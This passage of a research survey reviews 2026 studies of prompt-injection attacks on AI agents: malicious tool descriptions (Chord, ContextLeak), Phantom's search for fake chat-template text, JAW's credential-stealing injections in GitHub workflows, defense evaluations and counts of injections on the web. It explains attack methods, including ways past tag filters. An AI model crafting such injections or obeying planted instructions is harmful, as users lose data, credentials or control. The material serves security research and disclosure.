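2. A test agent performs five tasks with each companion available. If the agent uses the companion in fewer than three, Chord rewrites the description and tries again, up to three times.
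3. If the hijacking works, Chord tests whether the companion can collect the victim's data.
4. It also tests whether the companion can alter the victim's input or results.

| Collection | Tools tested | Hijacked | Data collected | Data altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |

In total, Chord hijacked the use of 50 tools, or about 76%. In one run, a companion changed a request for Netflix's stock price into one for Nike's.

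A tool counts as hijacked if at least one run succeeds in either position. If every run had a 10% chance of success, about 65% of the tools ($1-0.9^{10}$) would still count as hijacked after ten independent runs. The actual attacks were more reliable, with a median success rate among hijacked tools of 100% for companions that ran before the victim, and 60% (LangChain) or 80% (LlamaIndex) for those that ran after it.

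The agents in these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With the same LangChain companion tools running before the victim tool, hijacking succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-OSS-120B and 26% on Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning are generally more vulnerable because they can better infer how the two tools fit together. But Chord developed the companion tools on GPT-4o, so part of the difference could arise because they work less well on other models.

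Existing defenses helped little. AirGap limits the data an agent passes to a tool, yet attempts to collect data before the victim ran succeeded 55% of the time with it and 49% without it. The companions request data that seems relevant to the task, so their requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. ACE plans the task before considering which tools are installed, a precaution similar to CaMeL's. It then matches each step to a tool with a similar description, and in the researchers' demonstration it always chose the malicious tool.

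### Review, permissions and realistic tool sets

All of these attacks assume the malicious tool is already installed. Some platforms review tools to try to prevent this. Anthropic's *Review criteria* for its directory require a description to match the tool's behavior, and exclude descriptions that interfere with calls to other tools or contain hidden instructions. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models and tools, let developers publish tools without review.

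A reviewer who looks only for commands would miss most of the descriptions discussed here. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Honest descriptions averaged 4.03, those from the researchers' own search 4.00 and AMA's 3.81. Comparing descriptions with what the tools do is more promising, but honest developers' descriptions often fail that check too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, report that MCP descriptions often misstate or leave out important details. A tool can also load a new description from its developer's server after passing review, so a registry would have to lock the approved version or review the description again.

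Permissions limit what a malicious tool can do by itself. *MindGuard* (2025) assumes that users typically don't authorize untrusted tools to perform high-risk operations, and that ordinary permission systems would readily detect an attempt. But ContextLeak needs no access to the user's files, because the agent supplies the data. To stop the attack, a permission system would have to control what the agent sends to each tool. Jia and colleagues warn that strict filtering could also block information that legitimate tools need.

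AMA and the other attacks Dai and colleagues tested all became less successful when the agent had 20 tools instead of 10, and ContextLeak extracted less of the tool list as the number of legitimate tools grew. Real catalogs can be far larger. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* cites the automation company Zapier, whose catalog has 30,000 tools. An agent using a catalog that large would need a search step to shortlist tools, and a malicious tool would first have to make the shortlist. ContextLeak's tests skip this step by placing the malicious tool directly in the agent's list.

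## Automated tests of commercial agents: Phantom and Comment and Control

An attack that does well in the laboratory can do much worse on a product, as ContextLeak's malicious tools did on Claude Code. In AgentDojo, an agent that decides to forward an email can simply forward it. A commercial agent runs inside other software, which makes the attacker's job harder in several ways:

- The attacker doesn't know the system prompt or how the product presents outside text to the model.
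- Permissions may let the agent read a project's files but not change them.
- Filters may alter the planted text before the model reads it.
- A sandbox, or closed-off environment for running commands, may keep passwords out of the agent's reach.
- Stolen data is of no use to the attacker unless the agent can put it somewhere the attacker can see.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a problem that a company can't solve permanently, because agents keep gaining abilities and reading new kinds of content.

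In 2026, two projects automated attacks on commercial agents. Phantom, from February, searches for text that confuses the model regardless of the product built around it. *Comment and Control*, from May, first analyzes the software around the model, then writes an injection tailored to that software.

### Phantom: searching for text that imitates a conversation

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom, which writes injections that imitate the structure of a chat template so that the model treats part of a web page as a message from the user. Ye and colleagues had found that writing style alone can cause this role confusion. ChatInject also imitates templates, but Phantom searches for the imitation that works best on each target.

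The search is necessary because most commercial developers keep their templates secret. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collected 78 public templates. Language models rewrote these into 3,833 variants, and small random changes by a program brought the total to more than 20,000.
2. They trained a small language model to compress each variant into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the variant from that list. Similar templates get similar numbers.
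3. The program picks a new list of numbers, turns it back into text, tests the text and records a score.
4. A statistical model uses the scores so far to choose the next list. After 100 rounds, the program keeps the best template.

This is Bayesian optimization, a standard method for problems in which every test is expensive. Step 4 chooses the candidate $z$ with the highest expected improvement,

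$$\alpha(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(z)-f^{*},\,0)\big],$$

where $f(z)$ is the candidate's unknown score and $f^{*}$ is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.60. Candidate A will score either 0.58 or 0.64, with equal probability, and candidate B either 0.30 or 0.80. A has the higher average, but its expected improvement is only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for B, so the search tests B.

Deng and colleagues also tried a score that measures role confusion directly. They told the model to number its replies, and a wrong number meant the model had counted an invented exchange as real. This version used about a third as many tokens and did nearly as well on most models. But on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate in AgentDojo's Workspace domain fell from 73% to 35%, so confusing a model about the conversation evidently doesn't guarantee that it will carry out the attacker's task.

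### Phantom's results on AgentDojo

The table compares Phantom with AgentDojo's hand-written "important message". Each figure is the average attack success rate over the four domains.

| Target | "Important message" | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 29.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.7% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 90.5% |
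| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5% | 90.7% |
| Average | 39.9% | 79.8% |

Two other baselines imitated templates without a search. ChatInject averaged 38.5%, and published templates from related open models averaged 54.1%.

Gemini 3 Flash is the most striking case because it resisted the hand-written message almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, which the researchers attribute to it being worse at following complicated instructions. Letting Qwen-Flash reason first didn't help either, and Phantom's success against it rose in three of the four domains.

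Phantom's search contributes less than its lead over the baselines suggests. Phantom could choose among 178 templates, the 78 it started with and 100 new ones, and apparently chose them on the same cases that produced the final figures. The baselines used fixed text. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate in Workspace was already 58.4% before the search began and reached 68.2% after 40 rounds. The search made little difference on Qwen3-Max and GPT-4.1-mini. As with AgentVigil, much of the success came from a good starting collection of templates.

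Phantom searched again for each target, so the 79.8% isn't a transfer result in the usual sense, although the researchers describe Phantom as highly transferable. They don't report how a template found on one model performs on another. The closest evidence is the 54.1% for templates from related open models, which required no queries to the target.

Phantom's attacks are also easy to notice. In Workspace, GPT-4.1 completed 76% of user tasks when the hand-written message was present and 18% under Phantom's attacks. A user may well notice that the agent has stopped doing its work, though perhaps too late to stop a payment.

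The researchers also tested three defenses in Workspace: a detector, Spotlighting, and a filter that strips template-like tags from tool results. Spotlighting and the filter helped some models more than others, as Phantom's success rates on four of the targets show.

| Target | No defense | Spotlighting | Tag filter | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.8% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 12.3% |
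| GPT-4.1 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 74.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 63.6% | 41.6% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 40.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% |

The detector gave the most protection on all four, but when the hand-written message was present, it cut the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed from 78% to 37%.

A further test suggests how Phantom can get past a tag filter. The researchers changed the imitation markers in injections that had worked on Qwen3-8B, so that they no longer matched the model's real ones. The probability of the attacker's tool call stayed at 99.99%. It fell to 0.05% only when the researchers removed the punctuation that made the text look structured. A product that blocks only exact copies of its own markers may therefore leave much of the weakness in place.

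All eight targets are now old, and developers have begun training models against similar attacks. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 on fake chain-of-thought attacks suggest that this training can work.

### Phantom on 942 commercial agents

Deng and colleagues then ran Phantom inside a large technology company, on 942 commercial agents. They planted its text in web pages, image metadata and code repositories, and found 70 distinct vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker run commands, and others leaked private data. The researchers report that the vendors confirmed all the findings.

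The 70 vulnerabilities amount to about seven per hundred agents, far below the success rates on AgentDojo. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one flaw may affect several agents and the researchers don't report how many attempts each agent faced. Permissions and filters may also have stopped many attacks. The researchers give no results for simpler injections on the same agents, so the findings don't show that Phantom's search was necessary.

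Outside the company's 942 agents, they found that two popular open-source kits for building agents, OpenHands and AutoGen, passed text from web pages to the model without adequately cleaning it. After they reported the flaw, it received an entry in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

The most serious case involved AgentBay, an Alibaba Cloud product whose agent operates a computer desktop in the cloud. The researchers placed Phantom's text in the comment sections of public web pages. When the agent visited one of these pages to summarize it, the attack gave the researchers full control of the desktop. The provider verified the finding.

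### Comment and Control: fitting the attack to the workflow

Many software projects now use agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. On GitHub, where developers share code, GitHub Actions can start such an agent automatically when somebody posts a comment. On a public project, a stranger can write that comment, and the agent may have access to passwords and other credentials. n8n is a similar platform that connects business services.

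In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) present JAW, a system that looks for workflows where this combination is dangerous. The injection has to satisfy several conditions at once. It must start the agent, survive any changes the software makes to it, persuade the model despite warnings around it, and lead to actions that the software allows. JAW therefore collects information about the workflow before it attacks:

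1. It follows the workflow's code, often through several programming languages and repositories, to see whether a stranger's text can reach the agent. A solver works out what input would meet all the conditions along the way.
2. It runs a copy of the workflow with marked text and records how the software changes the text and where it ends up in the prompt.
3. It tests what the agent is able to do. JAW substitutes its own tool calls for the model's and notes which ones the software carries out.
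4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes an injection and a plan of the tool calls it should cause. JAW checks that the software allows those calls, runs the whole workflow, and revises the injection or the plan after a failure.

If the plan has $m$ tool calls and the agent carries out the first $k$, the attempt's progress is $k/m$. An injection that triggers three of four calls scores 0.75 and is a better starting point than one that triggers none. Testing the plan separately also shows whether an attempt failed because the model refused or because the software would have blocked the action anyway.

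### When the model agrees and the attack still fails

A model can obey the injection completely without giving the attacker anything. The software may block the command, the command may run in an environment without the secrets, or the secret may end up in a log that only the project's owners can read. Fendley and colleagues therefore count a credential as stolen only if it appears where an outsider could see it. JAW sometimes uses a language model to help decode the output, but only an exact match with the secret counts, which avoids the false alarms that TAP's judge produced.

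They compared JAW with two other automated attackers, the jailbreak method AutoDAN-Turbo and a search modeled on the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested three models on each of three workflows, and gave every attacker three trials of up to ten rounds on each of the nine combinations.

| Attacker | Model made a dangerous tool call | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
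| Search modeled on Nasr and colleagues | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| JAW without information on the agent's abilities | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| JAW | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Scoring only the model's behavior would have given the last two rows the same perfect result. All five successes by the two rival attackers came from one workflow whose code had little protection.

The comparison is better evidence of the value of information about the workflow than of the value of any search algorithm, because JAW analyzed each workflow before attacking it. Information about how to start the agent mattered most. Without it, JAW succeeded in only one of the nine combinations.

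### Affected workflows and fixes

The researchers collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub projects and 9,154 public n8n templates. JAW identified 4,174 of the GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of the n8n templates (under 0.1%) as hijackable. Many of the collected workflows probably contain no agent, so the hijackable share among those that do must be higher than 3.7%.

The 4,174 workflows rely on just 15 widely used components, including the official ones for running Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI on GitHub. A flaw in one component can expose hundreds of projects, and fixing it may protect them all. Of the nine GitHub examples the researchers describe in detail, six already had warnings in the prompt, and three of those six also had restrictions in the code.

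Fendley and colleagues ran the attacks only on private copies of the workflows, using fake secrets and setting the permissions themselves. This kept real projects safe, but an attack on an original workflow could yield less if its owner had granted the agent fewer permissions or stored nothing valuable there.

The researchers reported their findings to the developers of the components and, where applicable, to the projects using them, and allowed 45 days before publication. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received seven acknowledgments and seven full or partial fixes. GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake paid bounties. The paper doesn't say how many of the 4,174 workflows the fixes cover.

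Warnings in the prompt do not guarantee safety, and partial restrictions in the code often leave another route to the same result. The researchers recommend controlling the whole path by limiting who can start the agent, which credentials it holds and where it can send data. Requiring a project member to start the agent still leaves a gap, because an attacker may be able to change the text after the member has checked it.

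### What criminals are doing

Phantom and JAW found vulnerabilities, as did four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*. These findings show that attacks are possible, but not whether anyone outside research attempts them or whether such attempts do harm.

People do plant injections on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000. With two further sources, they confirmed about 15,300 injections. Many weren't criminal. Around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to expose automated visitors, while 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation.

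Some attempts are plainly malicious. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections on live sites, whose aims included financial fraud and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another company, Zscaler, had found fake versions of legitimate services with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

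Most of the planted text appears to be copied. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and that 99% of the injections explicitly told the model to override its task. Hofer and colleagues had found that GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands. Google scanned monthly archives of two to three billion pages and in April 2026 also reported little sophistication and no sign that attackers were using recent research at scale, though malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. One elaborate injection, meant to promote a business, seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

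However, these searches favor copied text because both began by looking for known phrases, an approach that Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also describes. An injection written by a language model to resemble ordinary content might contain none of those phrases. The scans show that copied injections are common, but generated ones could also be common and go undetected.

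The best evidence of criminal interest in automation comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on closed criminal forums. Sellers there advertised programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, with subscriptions from about \$150 a month. The programs in the examples hide an instruction in a chosen type of file. Proofpoint describes none that tests an injection on an agent and revises it, as the attackers in the research papers do. Some of the products may not work, since one PDF had the instruction in a place where an agent might never read it.

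Proofpoint considered these tools experimental and had not seen such attacks regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

There is much less evidence of harm, because the scans count planted text, not victims. Khodayari and colleagues estimated the risk with 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and the rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Those trials used the crude injections already on the web, so they give little indication of what an automated search for attacks could achieve.

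Harm could also go unrecorded. A public crawl contains no private emails, and a company that finds a stolen password in use may never trace it to a comment its agent read.
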